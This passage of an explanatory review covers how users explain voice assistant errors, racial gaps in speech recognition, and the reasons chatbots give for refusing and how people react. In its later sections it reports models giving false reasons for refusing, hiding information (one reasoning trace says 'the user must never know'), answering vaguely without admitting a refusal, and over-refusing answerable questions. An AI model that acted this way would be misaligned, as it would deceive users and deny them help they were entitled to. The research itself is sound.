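Users usually concluded that the device was stupid only after several failures. Most settled their expectations after it had failed between two and six times at an important task. One woman said she had given Siri the benefit of the doubt and then decided "you're always going to be rubbish". Luger and Sellen argue that Siri's built-in jokes led people to expect a social intelligence it didn't have, which may have made the disappointment worse. Google Now users treated it as a search engine with a microphone, and their expectations were more accurate.

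Neither group of researchers quotes a user who thought an assistant was ignoring them on purpose. The nearest case is that the woman who called Siri rubbish once thanked it sarcastically and swore that it answered just as sarcastically. Cowan and colleagues also mention a study in which children spoke louder, paused after each word or threatened Siri when it failed to recognise their speech. The threats are weak evidence that the children thought Siri could choose to obey, because children also threaten toys.

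Suspicions about the company were more common. Some of Cowan's participants complained that Siri sent them to Apple Maps or Bing when they wanted something else, and one called it "limited by its Appleness". Siri had heard and understood these requests correctly, but Apple had decided which apps it would use, so the limit resembles a prohibition more than an inability. Other participants suspected that Apple stored what they said and might sell it for advertising, and several had turned features off as a result, but they did not claim that Siri misunderstood them in order to sell them something. Chatbot users similarly suspect that a company has censored the answers.

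### What people try after an error

All 14 of Luger and Sellen's participants had learned to simplify their speech for their assistant. They used fewer and simpler words, spoke more slowly or changed their accent. They often began with a naturally phrased question, such as whether to take an umbrella, and then shortened it until it worked.

Myers, Furqan and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, watched 12 people use DiscoverCal, a voice-controlled calendar, over three sessions. When they ran into an obstacle, participants were more likely to guess at a solution than to use the visual aids or recall what they had learned. Errors in processing their language were the most common obstacle, but other obstacles were more likely to frustrate or confuse them.

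In *Try, Try, Try Again*, Myers, Laris Pardo and colleagues (2021) analysed 2,800 utterances from 50 people who had each attempted ten tasks. They looked for five tactics: repeating the request, simplifying it, changing the keyword, adding detail and starting again. If DiscoverCal doesn't understand "Plan an event", for example, a user might add detail by saying "Plan an event tomorrow at 3 PM", or also change the keyword by saying "Create an event tomorrow at 3 PM". Participants typically edited the details first and kept the keyword. They seem to have assumed that the system recognised the command but needed the information in a different form.

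The analysis used written transcripts, so it couldn't show whether anyone spoke louder or more distinctly. Laboratory recordings show that people speak louder to an assistant's voice than to a human one, though researchers disagree about whether they also exaggerate their pronunciation after an error. Older speech recognition software handled exaggerated pronunciation badly, so exaggerating could prolong the problem. A user who blamed their accent might then exaggerate, cause more errors, and see those errors as confirmation.

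Users usually gave up on voice assistants only for some tasks. One man stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several failures but still used it for tasks it did fairly reliably. Many of Luger and Sellen's participants would not let an assistant phone anyone because they feared an awkward call to the wrong person. One of Cowan's participants checked every alarm that Siri set and said this probably defeated the purpose of using it.

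The technical users said they were more willing to persevere, but people's accounts of their own patience may not match what they do. *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures May Cause Different Degrees of Frustration* (Goetsu and Sakai, 2020) cites a study of DiscoverCal that counted the words spoken by 50 participants. The study did not support the claim that technical knowledge made people willing to say more to finish a task. Earlier experience with voice assistants affected performance, but programming experience had little effect.

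### How often users find the real cause

Goetsu and Sakai compared users' explanations with what had gone wrong. They built a calendar for Amazon's Alexa that answered every failure with "Sorry, I cannot understand your request". Thirty young people, mostly computer science students, used it in Japanese for three tasks, two of which the researchers had designed to fail in particular ways. The researchers then interviewed the participants about each task and compared their answers with the record of the conversation.

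| Task | Most common explanation | Failures noticed | Average frustration (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an event step by step | It misheard me (46%) | 104 | 2.73 |
| Add an event in one sentence | It doesn't accept my wording (57%) | 178 | 3.97 |
| Rename an event "Christmas" | No idea (68%) | 199 | 4.40 |

Users who suspect mishearing can repeat the request more slowly, and those who suspect the wording can rephrase it. Neither approach worked in the third task. Alexa automatically converted "Christmas" into December 25, so the calendar treated the new name as a date and chose the wrong command. Saying "Christmas" more clearly would have produced the same date.

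Participants thought the calendar had misheard them in 130 of the 481 failures they noticed, but the researchers' classification implies that mishearing, complete or partial, caused at most about 42 of the 586 failures that occurred. At least two-thirds of the participants' mishearing explanations were therefore wrong. They were better at recognizing problems with wording, correctly identifying the problem 48% of the time when a request matched none of the calendar's expected phrases.

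Goetsu and Sakai conclude that people may tolerate mishearing better than a failure they can't explain. That is plausible, but the tasks that caused more frustration also produced more failures, and participants rated whole tasks rather than individual failures. The participants were also students who knew more about software than most people do. Goetsu and Sakai suggest that for some consumers every failure might have an unknown cause.

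### Unequal error rates

Some people have better reason than others to blame their accent. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They measured the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in a correct transcript. If someone says "set an alarm for six tomorrow" and the software produces "set an alarm for sick tomorrow", it replaced one word out of six, so the rate is 0.17. If it also leaves out "an", the rate is 0.33.

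The average word error rate was 0.19 for white speakers and 0.35 for Black speakers, or roughly one wrong word in five compared with one in three. The software got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of Black speakers' samples and under 2% of white speakers', according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*.

The gap between Black and white speakers was just as large when they used identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues traced it to the acoustic models, the part of the software that interprets the sounds of speech. A Black user who rephrased a request would not have addressed the cause. Users who blamed their accent were closer, but the fault lay in software that handled the accent badly. The researchers proposed training it on more varied speech.

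These figures describe systems from around 2020 and may not reflect today's error rates. The recordings were also of conversations, whereas people usually give assistants short commands, in which one wrong word may matter a great deal or not at all.

Pauses can cause misunderstandings, as accents can. One of Cowan's participants complained that if you pause, Siri starts acting on the half-finished sentence. That person could plan what to say before speaking, but planning wouldn't prevent the pauses of someone who stammers. Porcheron, Lee and colleagues followed 11 people who stammer for three weeks to learn where their smart speakers failed and how the participants worked around the failures.

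### Errors that feel like slights

Users can take repeated errors as a sign that a product wasn't made for people like them. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), African Americans said that recognition errors made them feel like outsiders and think about their race and where they came from. Having to adapt their speech is also a burden. Halcyon Lawrence, a professor of technical communication, told Scientific American for *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, "I don't get to negotiate with these devices unless I adapt my language patterns."

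In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) tested how errors affect users. A microaggression is a small everyday slight against a member of a marginalised group, which may be unintentional. The researchers randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few, so the number of errors did not depend on how well the software handled anyone's voice.

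In the undated interview *Identifying and Addressing Bias in HCI with Kimi Wenzel*, Wenzel said the research proved that people can interpret recognition errors as microaggressions, though "proved" is a strong word for one experiment. She also said that people of colour may have negative psychological reactions to these errors without knowing it. One possible mechanism is stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group. Wenzel and colleagues cite research linking it to anxiety, lower self-esteem and a tendency to withdraw from the activity.

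Users can take offence without thinking that the assistant meant any harm. A user may know that the software has no opinion of them and still conclude that its makers didn't test it on people who talk as they do. In Weiner's terms, only the company could have controlled the cause, so the user is angry at the company for its neglect. This is not the intentionality bias, because the user can be right that the error was an accident and that more care would have prevented it.

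### Assistants built on language models

The people in these studies used assistants that mostly matched speech to a limited set of commands. An assistant built on a large language model can interpret wordings its developers never listed, which should make the keyword theory less accurate. Speaking only in keywords may now do harm, because it removes context the model could have used. Users who spent years learning to speak in fragments may keep doing so without discovering that full sentences work better.

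The theories about accents and noise still fit, since even a capable model will go wrong if the audio is poor or unlike anything in its training. An older assistant that didn't understand would apologise or fall back on a web search, but a language model that hears "meal" as "mail" can give a fluent answer about mail, and a user could easily mistake the mishearing for a lack of intelligence. Still, a specific wrong answer is sometimes more useful than an apology, provided the user can see that it is wrong. Myers and colleagues cite research by Cho and others in which even an incorrect response gave people more information about why their command had failed than a generic one did.

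Luger and Sellen found that a few scripted jokes made some users expect too much of Siri. Today's assistants can hold a conversation, which probably gives users far more reason to do so. Users will probably also keep their theories about the company, because a better model doesn't change who chooses the default map or what happens to the recordings.

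## The reasons chatbots give when they refuse

Chatbots can say why they are declining a request, which older voice assistants rarely did. In tests with harmful requests, chatbots gave a reason in about three-quarters of their refusals, and most of the reasons were moral. It is harder to establish whether the reasons are true.

### Four kinds of reason

Li and colleagues sort refusals by the reason stated in the reply, whatever the real cause was. They gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts covering 14 kinds of harm, 132 from a test set of unsafe requests and 68 from logs of real conversations. Of the 3,200 responses, 77% were refusals, 17% complied fully and 4% complied in part. The table shows the reasons given in the 2,461 refusals.

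| Type of refusal | Example | Where it puts responsibility | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." | Nowhere | 567 | 23% |
| Capacity-based | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | The system | 19 | 1% |
| Policy-based | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | The developer's rules | 148 | 6% |
| Ethics-based | "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone." | The user's request | 1,727 | 70% |

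In a capacity-based refusal, the chatbot says it can't do what was asked, and in a policy-based refusal, it says it isn't allowed to. An ethics-based refusal comes closest to saying it is unwilling, because the chatbot presents the moral judgment as its own. Capacity-based refusals also include replies in which the chatbot says it has no body, feelings or opinions.

Many refusals mix these reasons. Llama 2, an older model, declined to write a terrorist recruiter's lines by saying "it's not within my programming or ethical guidelines". In such cases, the researchers chose the reason closest to the words of refusal, so they coded this one as policy. They also coded it as policy when another model said that its "design prevents" it from discussing explicit sexual content, although a user could easily take that for a technical limit.

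Two of the researchers separately coded 100 responses and agreed on the reason for all 77 refusals among them. They had refined the categories together over three practice rounds, so other people might agree less. GPT-5.5 matched their labels in 72 of those 77 cases and then coded the full set. Its accuracy is good enough for the large categories, but the capacity category is smaller than the error rate of about 6%, so the count of 19 is only a rough guide.

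Because every prompt was harmful, the figures also understate how common inability is in daily use. The refusal rate ranged from 95% for violent crimes to 47% for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. Li and colleagues did not ask users how they understood the replies, so the third-to-last column of the table describes the wording, not what users conclude from it.

### How models differ

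The overall shares hide large differences between models. The table gives the share of each model's refusals that fell into each category.

| Model | No reason | Capacity | Policy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 0% | 3% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 1% | 3% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 4% | 92% |
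| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 0% | 21% | 75% |

Only GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 usually refused without giving a reason. These models were older than the rest, and Li and colleagues suggest that their safety training may have been cruder. Of GPT-4o's bare refusals, 72% were the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request". Letting a model reason before it answered had no consistent effect on the rate of bare refusals, which fell from 18% to 9% for Qwen3-32B but rose from 9% to 15% for GPT-5.3.

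OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also almost stopped apologising. Those released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those released by early 2026 in 0 to 4%. Other companies' models don't fit this trend. The Llama 3.1 models, also from 2024, never apologised, while Qwen3-32B still apologised in 61% of its refusals. "I'm sorry, I can't" sounds as if the chatbot regrets being unable to help, so dropping the apology and adding a moral judgment probably makes a refusal sound more like a choice.

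In most of the models, between 55% and 91% of refusals described the request itself as wrong. A few also implied something about the user. When asked for instructions on paralysing someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. A user researching a crime novel would find their motives misjudged.

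### Declining for reasons other than harm

Many requests deserve a refusal even though answering them would hurt nobody. According to Li and colleagues, *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman and colleagues, 2024) extended the study of refusals to requests that are incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate or "humanizing". For example, a request to fix a program is incomplete if the user leaves out the code, and a request for a song recording is unsupported if the model can only produce text. An indeterminate request has no settled answer, and a humanizing one treats the model as a person, such as a question about what it did at the weekend.

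Only the unsupported request fails because the system lacks a capability. The incomplete request would fail with any assistant, human or machine, until the user supplied the code. A plain "I can't help with that" would hide this difference, and the user might conclude that the chatbot can't program.

*RefusalBench* (2025) tests models on questions they should answer only from a supplied text. If the text gives a car's price as $35,000 but no standard for what counts as expensive, the model should decline to say whether the car is expensive. If the text gives a product's adoption rate as 80%, the model should answer that the product is common. The refusal in the car example is an abstention, but it doesn't show what the model knows in general, because the test restricts the model to the text.

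Von Recum and colleagues cite several studies from 2021 to 2024 in which language models did poorly on unanswerable questions, and in which a model's confidence was an unreliable sign of whether it knew the answer. Those models are now old, but the findings suggest that a chatbot that says it doesn't know may be no better at judging its own knowledge than one that answers confidently.

### How reliably people can sort refusals

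Von Recum and colleagues tried to sort real refusals into their "cannot" and "should not" categories. They gathered 8,650 refusals from public collections of training data and chatbot conversations, and four people independently labelled 501 of them. All four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in 10% they chose four or more different categories between them. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.42 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

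Software did no better. The best classifier the researchers trained matched the annotators' majority choice 52% of the time, about the same as the best language model they tried. Random guessing would have matched about 8% of the time.

These figures cover all the categories together, and the researchers do not report how often people confused "cannot" with "should not". The mix-ups they describe are between two kinds of "cannot" or two kinds of "should not". For example, annotators confused information missing from the training data with events too recent to be in it, and the software confused illegality with breach of copyright. People are therefore probably better at separating "cannot" from "should not" than at telling all the categories apart. The researchers also picked unusual refusals to test the limits of their categories, and ordinary ones may be easier to classify.

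They blame much of the disagreement on refusals that gave no reason. For these, the annotators had to guess the reason from the request, as a user would. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by putting such refusals in their own category, which helps explain why their coders agreed much more often.

An instruction from the company that runs the chatbot is the clearest type of prohibition, but this evidence contains almost no examples because public datasets seldom include such instructions. Von Recum and colleagues therefore left this category out when they trained their classifiers.

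### What "I can't" means

People say "I can't" when they are unable to do something, when they aren't allowed to, or when they think it would be wrong. "I can't lie to her," for example, usually means that lying would be wrong. A chatbot that tells a would-be shoplifter "I can't help with that" may therefore be telling the truth, and few users would suppose that it knew nothing about shoplifting.

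In several of the examples that von Recum and colleagues use to define their "should not" categories, the chatbot says it "can't" do what the user asks. It replies "Sorry, I can't help with that" when a user wants the full text of a library book against the developer's instructions, and gives the same reply to requests for a dangerous virus, a song's lyrics and an erotic story. When a user asks for rap lyrics with a swear word in every line, it replies "Sorry, I can't say that word." The researchers also describe refusal as inability in their own definitions, where a refusal on legal grounds is the model "not being able to carry out the instruction".

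The ambiguity does more harm when both readings are plausible. In one example, a user gives a link to a news article from 2020 and the chatbot replies, "Sorry, I can't bypass paywalls." Von Recum and colleagues class this as respect for intellectual property. But a chatbot without internet access could not open the article even if it were free. A user who doesn't know which limit applies can't tell whether pasting in the text would help.

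Developers have sometimes asked for this wording. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes a rule that refusals should usually contain only a short apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply with the request". One of the rule's sample phrases, "I can't provide extremist content", describes a prohibition. The rule appears to be OpenAI's, since it also tells the assistant not to mention that OpenAI trained it. GPT-5.3 hardly ever apologised, so by early 2026 either the rule had changed or the training no longer followed it.

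The same rule forbids preachy refusals, and a model that explains its reasons can easily break it. *SpecEval* compares three models' replies to a request for a phishing message in which the user would pose as a recruiter to deceive a named employee. GPT-4.1 replied "Sorry, I can't assist with that request" and passed. Claude 3.7 said that it "cannot and will not" help and listed what was wrong with the plan, and Gemini 2 called the request dangerous and unethical. Both failed for being judgmental. Anthropic and Google never promised to follow this rule, so breaking it is not a fault in their models, but the reply that passed revealed the least about why the model had refused.

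Researchers' tools also tend to group refusals together, whatever reason the chatbot gives. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a detector that looks for the point where a model says it "cannot, will not, is unable to" do something or lacks the information. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) searches for phrases that include "i can't", "i do not have" and "it is not appropriate". This search flagged 633 of one Llama model's answers to medical questions as refusals, but only 18 of its answers to trivia questions. The model may have been more cautious about medicine or may have known less about it, and the count doesn't show which. Neither study needed to know why a model refused, but this limits what others can learn from their figures.

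Chatbots sometimes withhold an answer without saying that they are refusing. The detector in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* does not flag a lecture or a safer alternative if the model never says no. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but leaves out the core of what the user asked for. Li and colleagues also count such replies, which together with milder wordings such as "I don't feel comfortable" made up 10% of refusals. Someone who gets general advice instead of an answer may not realise that the chatbot refused, and so may not look for a reason.

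### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Nobody appears to have measured how often the reason a chatbot gives for refusing differs from the real one. Researchers would have to know the real reason independently of what the chatbot says. The evidence so far consists of individual cases in which the rest of the reply, or the model's other behaviour, contradicts the stated reason.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a small model called Zephyr was asked for the code of a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as a useful one. It answered that it was "not capable of writing code", then outlined how an attacker would build one. Its claim of inability was almost certainly false, since models of that kind could write simple programs. Chatbots have also cited ethics when they were unable to do a task, as when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 gave an ethical reason for not collecting data from a website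 it could not access.

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes an 86-turn conversation in which a model readily evaluated outside companies and even fictional organisations. (RLHF trains models on people's judgments of their responses.) When asked about the company that provided it, the model replied that the function was "not available" or that it could not judge without internal documents. It presumably had no internal documents from the other companies either, so the stated reason can't be the whole explanation.

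Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity", after learned helplessness, in which animals or people who have had no control over bad events stop trying even when they could succeed. The name describes the model's behaviour, and Lee makes no claim about the developer's intentions or the model's inner workings. One conversation with one model can't show how common the pattern is.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can show that a model left out information it had. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with its final answers on 99 politically sensitive topics, such as the Hong Kong protests. In nearly all the cases shown, the reasoning contained more words related to the topic than the answer did. A longer text will contain more such words anyway, so the size of the gap is hard to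 interpret. But where the reasoning contains facts that the answer omits, a lack of information can't explain the omission.

A model's reasoning can also conflict with the explanation it gives the user. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) includes a sample in which a model left Einstein out of a list of influential scientists. Its private reasoning included a remark that the user would find this odd, followed by "But the user must never know." The sample involves an omission rather than a refusal, and the researchers had told the model that its reasoning was private. It is therefore evidence that a model can hide its reason, but not that chatbots usually do.

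A milder mismatch appears in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026). One model often began its replies with a statement such as "I can't share my chain-of-thought" (its step-by-step reasoning) and then answered the question in full. The model had presumably just produced that reasoning, so "can't" probably meant "am not allowed to".

The way models learn to refuse gives little assurance that the reasons they give are accurate. *Refuse without Refusal* divides the sample refusals used in safety training into a statement that declines the request and a rationale for declining. The researchers trained some models on the statement alone, some on the rationale alone and some on both. A model can therefore learn the rationale as a separate piece of text, and this kind of training doesn't check that the rationale matches what led the model to refuse.

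Researchers could directly test whether a chatbot's stated reason for refusing matches the actual cause by setting the cause themselves. For example, they could switch off its web access, or add a rule against the task to its instructions, and see whether the reason it gives changes accordingly. Unwillingness would be harder to test this way, because a reluctance that comes from training can't be switched off for a single conversation.

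## How refusal style and frequency affect users

The wording of a refusal affects how people react to it, even when they can't tell whether the stated reason is true. The number of refusals they have already received can also affect their reaction. In experiments, people dislike bare refusals most, and giving a reason helps somewhat. People also rate vague or even false answers higher than honest refusals.

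Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, studied how people react when a chatbot denies a request. They note that a model may do this because it lacks the technical ability or because a policy restricts it. According to the summary by Nahar and colleagues, people found brief denials without a justification more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than more informative ones. Informative denials may be better received because they help people understand why the chatbot declined, or because they contain something people can use.

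### Five responses to the same request

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three refusal styles from Wester's work with a full answer and a partial one. Each of 480 American participants asked each of four chatbots two questions on topics they chose from a list. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Participants rated each reply right after reading it, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings.

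Each question came with a motive for the participant to imagine. A question about how to make fire without matches, for example, was worded the same whether the person asking was a camper learning survival skills or someone planning to burn the evidence of a crime. For some participants, the chatbots answered the benign requests in full and refused the malicious ones, while for the others they did the reverse. Each participant saw each style of refusal once.

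The table shows the average ratings implied by the researchers' regression, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Response | What the chatbot does | Satisfaction | Frustration | Seemed transparent | Felt disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gives specific information | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 1.88 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information and leaves out the specifics without saying so | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 2.14 |
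| Explained refusal | Declines and says why | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.08 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 2.98 |
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that." | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 3.46 |

Flat refusals scored worst on every measure. Adding a reason made the chatbot seem much more transparent but raised satisfaction by less than a point. Offering related information raised satisfaction by about the same amount, so both possible explanations for Wester's result may be partly right. Partial compliance did far better than either. It lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points compared with a full answer, while a flat refusal lowered it by 3.45.

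### An answer that hides the refusal

The partial answers did well at least partly because people did not recognise them as refusals. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write a reply that appeared cooperative but was vague or incomplete, and did not mention refusing. Their sample sentence begins "These processes typically involve several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions". When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, partial answers scored only 1.34 points below full ones, while flat refusals scored 4.18 points below.

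The transparency ratings are more troubling. Participants rated how open the chatbot seemed about its decision on what to disclose. Partial answers scored slightly higher than explained refusals, even though the chatbot admitted withholding information in the explained refusals and concealed that it was doing so in the partial answers. The difference is small, but the explained refusals should have scored much higher.

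A hidden refusal also misleads people about its cause. Someone who asks how to recover deleted messages from a relative's phone and gets a few generalities may conclude that the chatbot has little information about phones, when it may be withholding the method. The user doesn't learn that the request looked suspicious, so they have no reason to explain that the relative asked for help.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a general design approach, arguing that it respects users' autonomy while keeping to safety limits. They point out that people are similarly vague with each other out of politeness. But vagueness about a friend's cooking spares their feelings, while a chatbot's vagueness about a medicine or a legal deadline may leave users worse informed than they realise. This hardly seems to respect their autonomy if they don't know that anything is missing.

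The experiment also didn't test how people react when they discover the omission. Each participant saw one partial answer and rated it immediately, with no chance to compare it with another source. People who later discovered the omission might trust the chatbot less than if it had refused openly. For now, models seldom answer this way, which limits the risk. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found partial compliance less common than the other refusal styles. Reward models, which score responses during training, often ranked it low.

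### How much the user's motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people's reactions depend mainly on whether the reply matches their expectations and hardly at all on their motive. In their analysis of satisfaction, the effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 for the match with expectations and 0.000 for motive.

Both figures need qualifying. In the same survey, participants rated both their satisfaction and how well the reply matched their expectations. Someone annoyed by a reply will probably also say that it fell short of expectations, so the match figure doesn't show that expectations caused the annoyance. The analysis also included a rating of how far the chatbot should have complied, "taking into account the stated motivation". That rating would already include much of the influence of motive, which left little for motive itself to explain.

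Another regression in the paper allows a more direct comparison. Adding up its coefficients gives these averages for satisfaction:

| Response | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People with a benign motive were therefore less satisfied with an open refusal than people with a malicious motive, and slightly more satisfied with a full answer. These differences largely cancel out in an overall average. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite from the same regression, that people with malicious motives react worse to refusals. But the regression's individual coefficients can't be interpreted on their own, because it includes a separate term for whether the response suited the motive, which the response and motive together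 already determine. The totals of the coefficients can be interpreted, and they agree with the averages in the first table.

It makes sense that a camper would resent a refusal more than an arsonist would, since the camper has done nothing to deserve it. But participants only imagined these motives, and the researchers couldn't check whether they kept to their roles. All the questions were also harmless as worded, so most people would see a refusal as over-refusal, which is when a chatbot declines a harmless request it could have fulfilled. People may react quite differently when a chatbot refuses an openly dangerous request.

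### Rare and frequent refusals

Everyone in Zheng's experiment received four refusals, so the experiment couldn't show whether people react differently as refusals become more common. Nahar and colleagues' chatbot gave each participant 18 replies, of which none, two or four were refusals. Half of the groups that received refusals saw only "I'm unable to answer that question". The other half also saw a reason, either that the chatbot couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. These refusals were all presented as abstentions, with no mention of rules or ethics.

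Half of the remaining replies were correct, and the other half were hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce the hallucinations by altering correct answers. One question was whether American lawyers may lie for their clients, and the false answer was that they may exaggerate if it helps the case.

On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with the refusals was as follows.

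| Refusals among the 18 replies | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the gain was smaller and not statistically significant when they were frequent. Nahar and colleagues infer that a reason can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones. Repetition could also explain the difference, because participants who received two refusals saw each of the two reasons once, while those who received four saw each twice. A repeated reason may have read like a stock excuse, and participants might have accepted four refusals more readily if each had come with its own specific reason.

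Participants rated refusals near the bottom of the scale even when an explanation helped most. Those who received two explained refusals rated the chatbot's 18 replies 3.21 on average, slightly below the 3.38 from those whose chatbot never refused.

The refusal rates in the experiment are realistic, or perhaps low. The researchers based the higher one, 22%, on a test in which a model refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. They also cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but wrongly refused 57% of answerable questions. A model like that would frustrate its users far more than the chatbot in this experiment did.

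### Why people preferred false answers to refusals

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals. Correct answers scored 0.75 points higher than hallucinations, and the two together scored 1.94 points higher than refusals. Participants preferred hallucinations to refusals even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers, by 0.82 points on average.

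Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value a definite answer for its own sake, but the wording of the question may account for part of the result. Participants rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer", and a refusal doesn't contain one. A participant could give it a 1 and still think the chatbot was right to refuse. Participants also had nothing at stake in the answers. Someone about to sign a contract might prefer a refusal to a false statement about the law.

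Participants' opinions of the system as a whole support this more cautious reading. At the end, they rated it on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and whether they would use it again. The five groups' ratings did not differ significantly, even though one group had received four unexplained refusals. Disliking a refusal evidently didn't make participants think less of the chatbot, at least over 18 questions.

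Refusing some questions didn't lead people to rate the chatbot's other answers as more accurate or to think it was more confident in them. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people don't automatically see caution as good judgment. But the researchers rotated the refusals across the questions, so the chatbot refused without regard to difficulty, and half of the answers it did give were false. Participants who noticed some of these errors had good reason to doubt that the refusals reflected careful judgment. A chatbot that refused mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong might gain people's trust over time, but testing this would require a different experiment.

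Reactions also varied with need for cognitive closure, the desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Participants who scored high on this trait rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the chatbots that did refuse, while other participants showed no significant preference. High scorers were also worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations, so they may have the greatest need for a chatbot that refuses when it doesn't know the answer.

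### Reasons that fit the user's work

In both experiments, the researchers chose the questions and the participants had little stake in them. Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, studied refusals of work that people cared about. They asked 22 creative writers to bring three requests they would typically make to an AI, one each for planning, drafting and revising. A chatbot based on GPT-4o first fulfilled the requests, then refused them in several tones, as the researchers had instructed. The researchers interviewed the writers about their reactions.

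In every refusal, the AI said that it lacks the capabilities a human would bring, gave the opinion that it was inappropriate to ask an AI for this, and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a new café or reading a short story. The writers wanted an explanation and alternatives, but they disagreed about which explanations were good. Those who saw the AI as a tool preferred the statement about its capabilities, which they described as "objective" or "humbler", and some felt that the opinion was "scolding". Some who wanted a friendly collaborator thought the same kind of opinion was "caring". A few welcomed harsh criticism because it made them want to prove the chatbot wrong.

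Reasons for refusing worked best when they matched what the writer already believed about writing. One participant writing about a real religion asked for feedback, and the refusal made them worry that the chatbot might lead them towards a story their readers would dislike. Others accepted refusals of imaginative work because they wanted the result to be their own, but expected the chatbot to help with facts and grammar. Timing also mattered. One writer said that a refusal at the start, when ideas are still unclear, would make giving up easier. Another already knew what they wanted to write and found the refusal merely disruptive.

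The statement about capabilities is the most interesting for understanding what people think causes a refusal. The chatbot had already fulfilled the same requests in that session, so the writers knew that it could produce an outline or continue a story, but some still accepted a refusal based on its limits. They may have taken it to mean that an AI can't write as well as a human would, which the chatbot's earlier output didn't disprove. If so, an explanation that sounds like a claim of inability can actually be a reason not to ask.

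A sample of 22 writers aged 20 to 33 can't show how common any of these reactions is. The writers were also giving opinions in long interviews rather than trying to finish a piece of work. A writer who finds a refusal thought-provoking in a study might open another chatbot at home.

### Refusals in personal conversations

Zheng and colleagues found that flat refusals left people the most disturbed, which they defined as personally bothered, hurt or distressed, even though participants only imagined their motives for asking about subjects such as jokes and vaccines. A refusal may hurt more when someone has confided in the chatbot, for example by describing a bad week, because they have much more reason to take it personally.

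Many users in the 2026 study of mental health support suspected that the system had misjudged them as at risk. A refusal can suggest to these users that the system is now treating them with caution, which is close to being rejected. An explanation might make this worse if it reveals the reason for that caution, as when a chatbot says it can't discuss alcohol with someone who may be at risk.

Judging by Zheng's ratings, partial compliance would probably hurt such users least, but it might also be the most dangerous response. A person in a crisis who gets vague advice and doesn't know that the chatbot left things out may not look for help elsewhere. Neither experiment tested refusals in conversations like these, so the usual preference for softer refusals may not be a safe guide.

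### What satisfaction ratings leave out

Satisfaction scores are weak evidence of what people think caused a response. In Zheng's experiment, participants were almost equally satisfied with explained refusals and with redirections, which needn't give a reason. They could have attributed the explained refusals to a rule and the redirections to ignorance and still given the same scores. Qin and colleagues told the writers in advance that the chatbot would refuse, which keeps people from mistaking a refusal for a malfunction but also means they don't have to guess the cause.

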